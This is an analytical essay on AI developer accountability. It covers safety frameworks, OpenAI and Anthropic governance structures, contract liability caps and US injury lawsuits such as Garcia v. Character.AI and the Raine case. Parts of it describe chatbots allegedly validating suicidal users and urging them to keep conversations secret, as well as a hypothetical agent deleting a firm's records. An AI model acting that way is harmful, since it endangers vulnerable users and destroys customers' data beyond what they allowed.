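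A voluntary pause lasts only as long as the company wants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called Anthropic's recent actions first steps that the company hoped to formalise over time. He still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current. A company that pauses general release can also still use new models internally.

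OpenAI has narrowed its framework too. Until April 2025 it tracked persuasion, and would have rated a model Critical if the model could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from dealing with its share. Later in April, OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The old threshold was probably too high to have stopped that release, so the episode doesn't show that removing the category caused harm.

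### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

A board can overrule executives who misapply a framework, if its members are willing and know enough to do so. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. It also kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, which matters more for safety than the shares do.

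OpenAI needed two state governments to approve this change, or at least not oppose it. State attorneys general police charities in the US, and they can sue if a charity's assets go to something other than its stated purpose. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it is based, agreed not to oppose the change on certain conditions. Jennings published hers in a *Statement of No Objection*, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

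On questions of safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. This is much stronger than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, which is to balance the two. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can stop a release even if OpenAI's own rules would permit it. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board, not the company's, but may observe the company's board meetings. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

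These powers are useful only if the people who hold them have reason to use them. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. These directors were therefore supposed to run the business and also supervise it on the charity's behalf. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including the chair, who did not also sit on the company's board. Two directors can raise an objection, but they need support from other directors to win a vote.

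If the committee fails to act, the attorneys general can go to court without owning shares or proving that anyone was injured. A ChatGPT user who thinks the committee approved a dangerous model can only complain to the attorneys general. They may find it hard to tell whether the directors ignored profit, because directors who want an early launch can usually justify it by appealing to the mission, for example by saying that people will benefit from the product or that revenue will pay for research.

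### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has no parent charity. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that give it the right to elect directors but no claim on profits. The original design let the Trust elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The Trust can now elect four of seven.

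The Trust kept that right when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but the founders also gained power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. That vote elects the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose, so the founders can fill those seats even if every other shareholder objects. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the offering, but their shares carry no general vote, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The founders can therefore resist investors who want faster releases, but also those who want slower ones.

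The Trust can't directly order Anthropic to withhold a model. It can replace directors who approve releases it considers reckless, but that takes time, and a launch may be days away. Its quicker powers come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it gets regular briefings, can request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. The board could remove these powers by amending the policy, after consulting the Trust, but directors might hesitate because the Trust could then vote most of them out.

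The Trust also has to use its rights. In early October 2026 it had filled only three of its four seats, which left the board evenly split between its appointees and the other directors. The chief executive breaks ties (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), so the Trust's directors could not outvote the others while the fourth seat was empty.

The trustees' independence from investors has made them hard to hold to account. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. The agreement governing the Trust was not public in October. In 2023 Anthropic said that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the Trust without its consent, and that the company and some large, long-standing shareholders could enforce the agreement. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together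 to overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust can check the founders only while the employees don't side with them. That may still be a real check because many employees worry about safety, although they also own stock.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation, and no outside body appoints directors to protect a safety mission.

### Who can sue over a mission

Shareholders are usually the only people who can enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to the public, because corporate law treats directors as managers of other people's property. Directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders, who can sue if directors neglect those duties. Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations expands what directors must weigh, but it states that they owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit.

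The reason for this restriction is that almost anyone could claim that a widely used AI model affects them, and directors could hardly run a company if each of those people could challenge every decision. People harmed by a model have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

Shareholders who sue have a difficult case. The directors win if their decision was informed, they had no personal financial conflict, and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. A board that read a long safety report and then chose to release the model would probably win.

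Anthropic's share offering made the duty somewhat easier to invoke. While the company was private, shareholders needed a 2% stake to sue, which would have cost billions of dollars. Now that it is listed, they need only $2 million in shares, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83, and they can combine their holdings. Small investors worried about safety could therefore bring a case together. So could investors who believe the directors have sacrificed too much profit for safety, because the duty is to balance the interests, not to put safety first.

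Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated tens of millions of dollars to it, sued in federal court in 2024 to enforce its mission. He argued, among other things, that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI's leaders had breached it by pursuing profit. He already owned a rival developer, xAI. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, and called Musk's chances on the trust claim a toss-up.

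The case went to trial in spring 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. *Musk v. OpenAI* therefore ended without deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or whether a donor can hold an AI company to one. When an organisation drifts from its purpose over several years, there may be no single act that clearly starts the time limit for suing, and a donor who waits for clear proof can miss the deadline. Attorneys general are better placed, since they can demand conditions before a change takes effect, as they did with OpenAI.

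### Measuring whether companies keep their promises

Outsiders can check whether a company keeps a voluntary promise, even if they can't enforce it. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from leading AI companies, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on these commitments, giving credit for behaviour that each company had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%.

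The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 may have protected their models but kept quiet about it so as not to help thieves, and they would still have scored zero under the rubric. A company could also get credit for describing a safeguard that works badly. The scores are therefore best read as a measure of how much evidence companies gave the public that they had kept their promises. By that standard 53% is poor, since the companies had chosen to make the promises and could easily have reported on them.

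The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, which grades companies on their overall safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, expert reviewers graded eight companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. The grades depend on the reviewers' own standards, so a company could keep all its promises and still get a low grade. It could also raise its grade by making promises that nobody had yet tested.

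Companies also review themselves. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and found several lapses, which are still listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, so they could have underestimated the danger. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval encouraged rushed work.

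That explanation is plausible, and a company trying to hide its failures would be unlikely to volunteer a three-day delay. Still, Anthropic itself found the breach, decided how much it mattered and then relaxed the rule. Its current policy provides for a third party to review compliance about once a year. The reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether it was right about the risks.

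## Contracts with customers and users

A paying customer can hold a developer to its promises in a way that a reader of its safety framework can't, because a court or an arbitrator can enforce a contract. But the developer writes the contract, and most customers accept it with a click.

### What the standard terms promise

A warranty is a promise about the quality of a product. OpenAI warrants to its business customers that its services will broadly match their documentation. In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to sign the contract and that signing won't break its own corporate rules. Otherwise, both companies sell their models "as is" and disclaim any promise that the output will be accurate or suit the customer's purpose. A business that gets a dangerous answer from Anthropic's model may therefore struggle to name a promise that Anthropic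 broke.

Even a customer who proves a breach faces a cap on damages. ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks online terms, found clauses of this general type on 281 of 343 platforms (*Exceptions to aggregate liability cap*, 2026), so AI companies are not unusual in having them.

| Terms | Most the company agrees to pay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, business | Fees from the previous 12 months |
| Anthropic, business | Fees from the previous 12 months |
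| Google Cloud | Fees from the previous 12 months |
| OpenAI, consumer | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is more |
| Anthropic, consumer | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is more |
| Google, consumer | $200 in one version, $500 or 125% of 12 months' fees in another |

The two versions of Google's consumer terms, both captured by ConductAtlas, probably apply in different regions. Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and $120 under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Anthropic's terms also exclude damages of every kind, so a customer could recover up to $120 only if a court refuses to apply that exclusion.

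All three companies indemnify business customers against intellectual property claims, such as copyright claims, which means they promise to cover what the customer owes the claimant. Google Cloud, for example, covers claims over both its training data and what the model generates. None of these indemnities covers safety failures. If a clinic's AI assistant recommends a dangerous dose and the patient sues the clinic, the developer has not promised to cover what the clinic owes. A plausible reason is that the developer alone chose the training data, while the danger of a wrong answer depends heavily on how the customer uses it.

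Customers must also indemnify developers. A business that builds an application on OpenAI's models must cover third-party claims against OpenAI related to that application, and the clause makes no exception for harm caused by a fault in the model. Anthropic requires less of its business customers, who must cover claims about the data they supply or about uses that break Anthropic's rules, but not to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of contract or violation of law.

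Those rules include a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses. Anthropic can require customers to provide information about how they use the model, and can suspend those who break the policy. This makes deployers accountable to the developer, which may be the only company able to spot the same abuse across many deployers. A breach of the rules can also help the developer defend itself if an injured user sues.

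Developers keep broad rights to change or withdraw a model. Anthropic can end a business contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can also suspend service if continuing would cost it materially more, and it accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. When OpenAI notifies a customer of an update that materially reduces what its services can do, the customer has five business days to decide whether to leave. According to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud gave itself the right in September 2026 to end a contract immediately if it reasonably judges that a customer's serious breach can't be fixed. Some of this freedom is good for safety, since a developer that finds a dangerous fault should be able to withdraw the model that day, though it could still owe customers refunds.

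Disputes often go to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge. OpenAI requires it for businesses and consumers, although consumers can opt out within 30 days of opening an account. Anthropic requires it for businesses but sends consumers to the courts in San Francisco. OpenAI also bans class actions, in which many people sue together. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $240, so for small losses a class action is often the only realistic lawsuit. OpenAI lets consumers use small claims courts, and it groups similar arbitration claims into batches of up to 50 when the same lawyers bring at least 25. But arbitration is usually private, so one customer may never learn that others suffered the same failure.

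### A $5 million loss under a $100,000 contract

Suppose a firm has paid $100,000 over the past year for an AI agent that manages its files. The agent then deletes the firm's customer records. The firm loses $4 million in profits while it is closed and spends $1 million rebuilding the records.

Anthropic's business terms exclude lost profits and lost data, which removes the $4 million from the firm's claim. The firm could argue that the $1 million is a direct loss, and Anthropic could reply that it is the price of the lost data. Even if the firm wins that argument, the cap reduces its claim to $100,000, or 2% of its total loss. The cap also applies if the firm sues for negligence or product liability instead of breach of contract.

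OpenAI's terms have the same cap but more exceptions. What the firm could recover from OpenAI depends on what it can prove.

| What the firm proves | Most it can recover under the contract |
|---|---|
| The agent made a mistake, but OpenAI broke no promise or duty | Nothing |
| The agent didn't work as the documentation described | $100,000 |
| OpenAI broke its security commitments, and this caused the loss | $100,000, which can include lost profits |
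| OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully | The full $5 million |
| OpenAI had labelled the agent a beta or preview product | Nothing |

The security exception lets the firm claim for lost profits, but it doesn't lift the cap. ConductAtlas found the same exceptions to the cap in OpenAI's January 2026 business terms.

Gross negligence means an extreme departure from ordinary care. The firm might prove it by showing that OpenAI's internal tests found that the agent often deleted databases, and that OpenAI released it without a warning. The test results would be in OpenAI's files, and arbitrators usually order companies to hand over less evidence than courts do. OpenAI could also blame the firm for giving the agent too much access or failing to keep backups. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf and for supervising them in proportion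 to the possible consequences.

The cap on damages in Anthropic's terms has no exception for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. California law governs the contract for customers outside Europe, and the state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, though it can limit them for an ordinary breach of contract. Few AI failures are likely to be wilful, so the cap will probably hold for most customers.

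The cap depends on how much the customer spends, regardless of how much it could lose. A firm that paid $2,000 for the same agent and suffered the same loss would recover at most $2,000. Unless an exception applies, *q* in the earlier formula for a rushed release is at most 2% for the larger customer, so the threat of a contract claim gives the developer very little reason to delay a launch.

### Why developers limit what they owe

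The usual argument for capping liability is that a developer can't foresee or price every use of a general-purpose model. Two customers might each pay $100,000 a year, one to write advertisements and the other to help run a chemical plant. A bad answer could cost the plant thousands of times more than it would cost the advertising firm. If the developer accepted full liability at a single price, the advertising firm would in effect be paying for the plant's insurance. To charge each customer for its own risk, the developer would have to investigate what every customer does.

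The customer can also often prevent a loss more easily than the developer can, because it knows which records are irreplaceable and can back them up or deny the agent permission to delete them. Anthropic accordingly makes its business customers responsible for judging whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should check it first.

A developer also sells the same model to all its customers, so one fault can hurt many of them at once. If the deletion fault caused 1,000 firms to lose $5 million each, the total loss would be $5 billion. With each firm's claim capped at $100,000, the developer would owe at most $100 million. Anthropic tells consumers that it would not offer its services on these terms without the liability limits. Full liability could well raise prices or keep some products off the market.

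These are good reasons to limit liability, but weaker reasons for a limit that ignores what caused the loss. A customer can't retrain the model, and it usually can't see the tests that might have revealed the fault. If the developer knew before release that an agent tended to delete files, it was better placed than any customer to prevent the damage. A contract could set a higher cap for faults the developer knew about and failed to disclose. It could also let customers with high-risk uses pay more for a higher cap.

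### What large customers can bargain for

OpenAI's terms allow for negotiated changes, because a signed order form, which sets out a particular customer's purchase, overrides the standard agreement where the two conflict. But neither side may make public statements about the agreement without permission, so there is little public evidence of the terms large private customers obtain.

Customers commonly ask for security reviews, audit rights and a service-level agreement. In a service-level agreement, the provider promises, for example, that the service will be available 99.9% of the time, and typically compensates customers with credit towards future bills if it is not. A model that is always available but gives dangerous answers would meet that target. OpenAI already gives business customers a confidential copy of an independent security audit on request, once a year. The audit covers the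 company's security policies and controls, such as those that protect customers' data. Receiving it does not entitle a customer to see a model's safety tests or to get an explanation when an agent deletes the customer's records.

The US government's terms are public. The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, approved a version of the OpenAI agreement on April 30, 2026. In that version, OpenAI gave up arbitration and the government's duty to indemnify it. OpenAI must refund unused fees if it discontinues a service, and it needs the government's consent before it materially reduces one. It can't materially change the agreement unless both sides sign. The liability cap no longer applies to fraud, or to death or injury caused by OpenAI's negligence.

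But an agency that lost records worth $5 million would still face the 12-month cap unless it could prove fraud, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The injury exception may also help injured people less than it seems to, because the agreement gives no rights to anyone outside it. And although the government no longer indemnifies OpenAI, it promises that its applications won't lead to third-party claims against the company. OpenAI could try to use that promise to recover some of the costs an indemnity would have covered.

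According to the agreement, some of the standard terms conflict with procurement law, so the government didn't win all these changes by being a valuable customer. A legislature could give hospitals or schools similar protection so that each doesn't have to negotiate for it.

Procurement contracts can also require the buyer to follow safety practices. Agencies that use OpenAI's models through its federally accredited cloud service must have a person review AI-written code before they use it. They must also watch for abuse and tell OpenAI about notable spikes in the most serious kinds of abuse.

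A large customer's best leverage is probably the threat of leaving. Anthropic's business customers can end their contracts at any time. An OpenAI customer that has committed to a minimum spend may have to pay the remainder if it leaves, unless OpenAI broke the contract. A buyer can also use its leverage to press for weaker safety limits, as the Defense Department did in its dispute with Anthropic.

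### When the deployer's product fails

A person who uses a deployer's product will usually complain to the deployer first. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that a passenger could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer.

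The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages, or C$812 with interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the sum is small, but the same reasoning would apply to much larger losses. The chatbot's supplier was not part of the case. To recover damages from a supplier, an airline would have to show that the supplier broke a promise in their contract, which is hard if the chatbot was sold "as is".

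Anthropic requires business customers to warn users that they should check a model's factual claims. Such a warning might help a deployer in some cases, but it probably would not have helped Air Canada, because the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have had to check one part of the airline's website against another.

Sometimes an injured person can sue the developer instead of the deployer. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen candidates, and every application failed. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024, federal judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. According to the complaint, the employers had handed the job of rejecting candidates to Workday's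 software.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. In July she included applicants screened with HiredScore, a set of AI tools that Workday had acquired. These rulings show that a supplier's contracts with employers don't necessarily protect it from claims by the people its software screens, because they are suing under anti-discrimination law. Lin did not decide in either ruling whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

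The same theory may not apply to the developer of a general-purpose model. Lin distinguished Workday's software from spreadsheets and email programs, which play no part in deciding whom to hire. The developer could argue that its model is more like a spreadsheet, especially if it had forbidden customers to use the model for hiring. OpenAI's consumer terms, for instance, ban using output about a person to make employment decisions about them. That defence would be much weaker if the developer marketed its model for hiring.

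### Where the contract stops

Consumer law can override terms that a customer has accepted. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a term that a consumer had no chance to negotiate is not binding if, contrary to good faith, it puts them at a significant disadvantage. The directive lists limits on a seller's liability for a customer's death or injury among the terms that may be unfair. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 bars traders from limiting their liability for death or injury caused by negligence. EU product liability law also forbids manufacturers to contract out of their liability to injured people.

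OpenAI publishes separate consumer terms for these countries, the *Europe Terms of Use*. In its terms for other countries, OpenAI concedes that some of the limits may not apply everywhere. Business customers get less of this protection because they are generally expected in law to look after themselves, which is a doubtful assumption about a two-person firm accepting a developer's terms online.

Third parties never accepted any terms, so the caps and arbitration clauses generally don't bind them, but they also have no contractual promise to enforce. A hospital attacked with the help of a coding assistant, for example, has to rely on injury law. If the hospital wins, the contract may still determine who pays. If the attack came through a deployer's application, OpenAI's indemnity clause could let OpenAI pass the cost to the deployer, which may be much smaller and whose insurance may exclude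 claims about AI.

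## Injury lawsuits in the United States

People can bring an injury lawsuit without having a contract with the developer. A family can sue OpenAI over a relative's death whether or not that relative used ChatGPT. Most of these suits rely on product liability, rules that courts developed for cars, drugs and factory machines. The family must show that the chatbot is a product, that it had a defect, and that the defect caused the injury. The developer can then raise defences. Lawyers usually add a negligence claim in case the product claim fails.

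Suppose a man tells a chatbot over several weeks that he is thinking about suicide. The chatbot answers warmly, agrees that his outlook makes sense and suggests that he keep their conversations private. He dies, and his widow sues the developer.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

The widow wants the chatbot to count as a product because strict liability generally covers products and not services. The classic examples of products are objects such as cars and chairs. Courts have also tended not to treat ideas and words as products, even when a video game or a film allegedly inspired a killing. A developer can therefore argue that a chatbot only supplies words.

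Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI produced an early and influential ruling. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with the app's chatbots, which play fictional characters. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, and the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

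On May 20, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida signed an *Order* (2025) that let most of the case proceed. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expression within it. Garcia made both kinds of claim, objecting to what the characters said about sex and suicide, but also to the app's failure to check users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, and the decision to give the characters human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

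This distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to the other software Conway discussed. In one Florida case, a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. That claim had little to do with the app's words, whereas a chatbot's design does harm through what the chatbot writes. The widow would do better to argue that the developer should have built a system that steers suicidal users towards help than that the chatbot should not have written a particular sentence. But a jury would have to read the chatbot's sentences to decide whether the design was bad, so the developer could keep arguing that the case is really about expression.

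The order also matters to companies that supply models to other businesses. Google argued that it had not made or distributed Character.AI. Conway allowed the claim against it to proceed on the theory that Google had made a component of the app. A component maker can be liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in integrating the component into a product and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and intellectual property to the app and provided computing services the app could not have existed without. It would not have been enough for the app to use technology similar to something Google had published.

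If other courts accept this theory, a patient harmed by a clinic's AI assistant might be able to sue the developer of the underlying model. The patient would still need evidence of how closely the developer worked with the clinic's supplier. A developer that only sold access to a sound general-purpose model would have a much better defence than one that helped adapt it for medical use.

Conway also let Garcia pursue her claim that Google had aided Character.AI's wrongdoing, which requires showing that Google actually knew of it. Garcia alleged that Google employees had studied the dangers of an earlier chatbot, LaMDA, and that Google had refused to release it for safety reasons. Internal safety research can therefore become evidence against the company that paid for it. This gives companies a reason to do less of this research, although a company that never looks for dangers may have trouble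 showing that it took reasonable care.

### Two tests for a defective design

California uses two tests for design defects, and a plaintiff can rely on either. The state's Supreme Court set them out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about an industrial loader.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The widow could argue that nobody expects a general-purpose assistant to encourage a suicidal person to hide his thoughts from his family. The developer could reply that people have no settled expectations of such a new product, or that they know chatbots make mistakes. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited this test to cases in which jurors can judge from everyday experience how safe a product should be. A jury can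 probably judge a chatbot's replies this way, but it would find it much harder to judge how often a safety filter should work after 200 messages.

The other test weighs risk against utility. A jury considers how likely and serious the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for users. In California, once the widow shows that the design caused the death, the developer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Many other states require the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design, which is difficult for someone who has never seen how the model works.

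The Raines have an unusual advantage because the alternative they propose is close to one they say OpenAI had already used. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI originally instructed ChatGPT to refuse outright when users asked about self-harm. They allege that five days before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI replaced this with instructions not to encourage self-harm, but also never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, two months before the Raines' son Adam died, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content and told the model to take extra care instead.

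A flat refusal is not obviously safer, though. Someone who has nobody else to talk to may do better with a chatbot that responds to what they say and suggests a crisis line than with one that refuses to discuss the subject. Refusals save lives overall only if they prevent more deaths than they lead to, so a court would need data on how users fared under each design.

Besides having the chatbot refuse or continue indefinitely, the developer could design it to end a conversation after repeated signs of danger, contact a parent, or turn off features that make it seem like a friend. Each option has drawbacks. For example, alerting a parent could protect one teenager but expose another to abuse at home. The risk-utility test lets a jury consider such trade-offs, but the 12 jurors have no special training and must decide questions that the company's specialists may have argued over for months.

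### Warnings and reasonable care

A product can be defective because it lacks a warning, even if its design is sound. Under California law, a manufacturer has to warn of risks that it knew or could have known about from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. A notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" tells the man to check its facts, but it doesn't warn him that long conversations might deepen his despair, or tell his wife what to watch for.

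The widow would also have to show that a better warning would have changed what happened. Character.AI's founders argued that Garcia should have had to show that she monitored her son's technology or routinely read warnings. Conway disagreed, finding it enough at that stage for Garcia to allege that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. At trial, a defendant could still try to prove that a parent ignored warnings or already knew about the risk, either of which can defeat this claim in Florida.

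A negligence claim can succeed even if a court decides that a chatbot is a service. Evidence about a release review matters most in this kind of claim. The Raines' allegation that OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week is more useful for showing carelessness than a defect, since a product can be safe despite a poor review.

But the company must first have a duty to take care. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide unless they had a special relationship, such as a hospital's with a patient in its custody. Garcia conceded that Character.AI had no physical custody of her son. Conway instead found a duty because the defendants had allegedly released a product that created a foreseeable risk they were in a position to control. This reasoning could apply to almost any widely used chatbot, but it doesn't establish how much care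 is enough.

Conway dismissed one claim outright, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law requires extreme and outrageous conduct for such a claim, and usually offensive physical contact. The defendants' alleged conduct was also directed at Sewell rather than his mother, who was not present when it happened.

### Causation and the user's own conduct

A widow who sues a chatbot's developer over her husband's death doesn't have to prove that the chatbot was the only cause. In California, she has to show that it was a substantial factor. Even this can be hard, because people who confide in a chatbot about suicide may have been ill for years. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Some of them would have died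 even if ChatGPT had never existed, so the fact that someone used it before dying is weak evidence that it contributed to the death.

The chat records can provide better evidence, because they may show when a user's mood changed, what the chatbot wrote next and what the user did afterwards. The Raines allege that their son went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, and that messages mentioning self-harm increased tenfold. The chatbot may have made him worse, or he may have turned to it more often as he became more distressed. The content of the replies matters more than these counts. A chatbot's effect is easier to identify if it talked a user out of telling someone who could have helped than if it merely failed to recommend a therapist.

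OpenAI denied causing Adam's death when it answered the complaint in November 2025. It said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. The case could still succeed even if both claims are true, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and undermine that recommendation in the next.

OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. Its terms barred people under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its protections. In product cases, misuse is a strong defence mainly when the manufacturer could not have foreseen it. OpenAI had written instructions for conversations about suicide, so it will struggle to show that it didn't expect them. Its argument may be stronger when a user disguised his purpose to get around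 a safeguard, although a developer can foresee some of that too.

Terms of service protect a developer less against injury claims than against claims for business losses, which they usually cap. A minor can generally cancel a contract, and Garcia cancelled any that her son had made with Character.AI. The terms can still help a developer show that it warned people or that a user behaved unreasonably. California juries can divide responsibility, so if damages came to $10 million and the jury attributed 30% of the fault to the user, the company would owe at most $7 million.

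### Free speech and Section 230

Developers also argue that the law protects what their models write, whatever its effects. In Garcia's case, the defendants relied on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so they invoked its users' right to receive its output. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida agreed that they could assert that right, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

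Conway's main reason was that the defendants had not explained why words a language model strings together count as expression. They compared the app to video games and social media, which both have some First Amendment protection. She replied that they had to show how chatbots resembled those media. Video games communicate ideas through plots, characters and dialogue that people create. She also drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who questioned whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company hands a decision to an AI tool.

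FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, thought this was plainly wrong. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that putting words together to convey information is the essence of speech, whatever technology a speaker uses. FIRE wanted an appeals court to decide the question immediately. Its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss the case. A company with a good constitutional defence may therefore spend years and a great deal of money before a higher court considers that defence, which puts pressure on the company to settle.

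The law can protect chatbot output from censorship without letting a company escape liability whenever its product does harm through words, since it already holds people liable for some speech, such as defamation. Output deserves that protection because users read chatbots for ideas and information, and it would be odd if a state could freely ban a model from criticising the governor. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), about a man who had urged strangers online to kill themselves, the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state could punish him for assisting a suicide through speech but not for merely advising or encouraging one. If courts treated chatbots the same way, the widow's case would be weaker than one in which the chatbot had given practical help.

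Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A person defamed in a Facebook post therefore usually has to sue the author, not Facebook. OpenAI raised Section 230 as a defense in the Raines' lawsuit. A developer can argue that a chatbot only rearranges material from other people's writing and the user's prompts. But the law doesn't protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the content, and a chatbot composes its replies. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection.

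Plaintiffs have a second answer to Section 230, which is that they are suing over the company's own design rather than anything a user posted. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court accepted this argument and let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. The argument works well against chatbot features such as memory or a tendency to prolong conversations. Conway's order in Garcia's case does not rule on Section 230, so it is no guide to how the law applies to chatbots.

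### Settlement in Florida

Conway's order was a limited victory for Garcia, who still had to prove her allegations, and it bound no other court. But law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, predicted that the order would encourage more lawyers to sue. He thought such early wins might give families false hope, or the suits might eventually overwhelm the AI industry.

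Garcia's case never reached a trial that could test either prediction. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit but gave them 90 days to complete the deal or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Legal Newsline dates Conway's dismissal order to January 7. The deal was part of a wider settlement with several families. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability, Fortune (2026) reported. In late February, lawyers were still disputing fees from the settlement, which Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* described as pending. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

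A settlement can give a grieving family money sooner and spare them a trial. But this one left no final answer to the two most important questions in the case, whether the app was a product and whether its output was speech. Without a verdict, the public gets no finding about what went wrong, and other developers, who can't see what the companies paid, learn less about how much a similar mistake could cost them.

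### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

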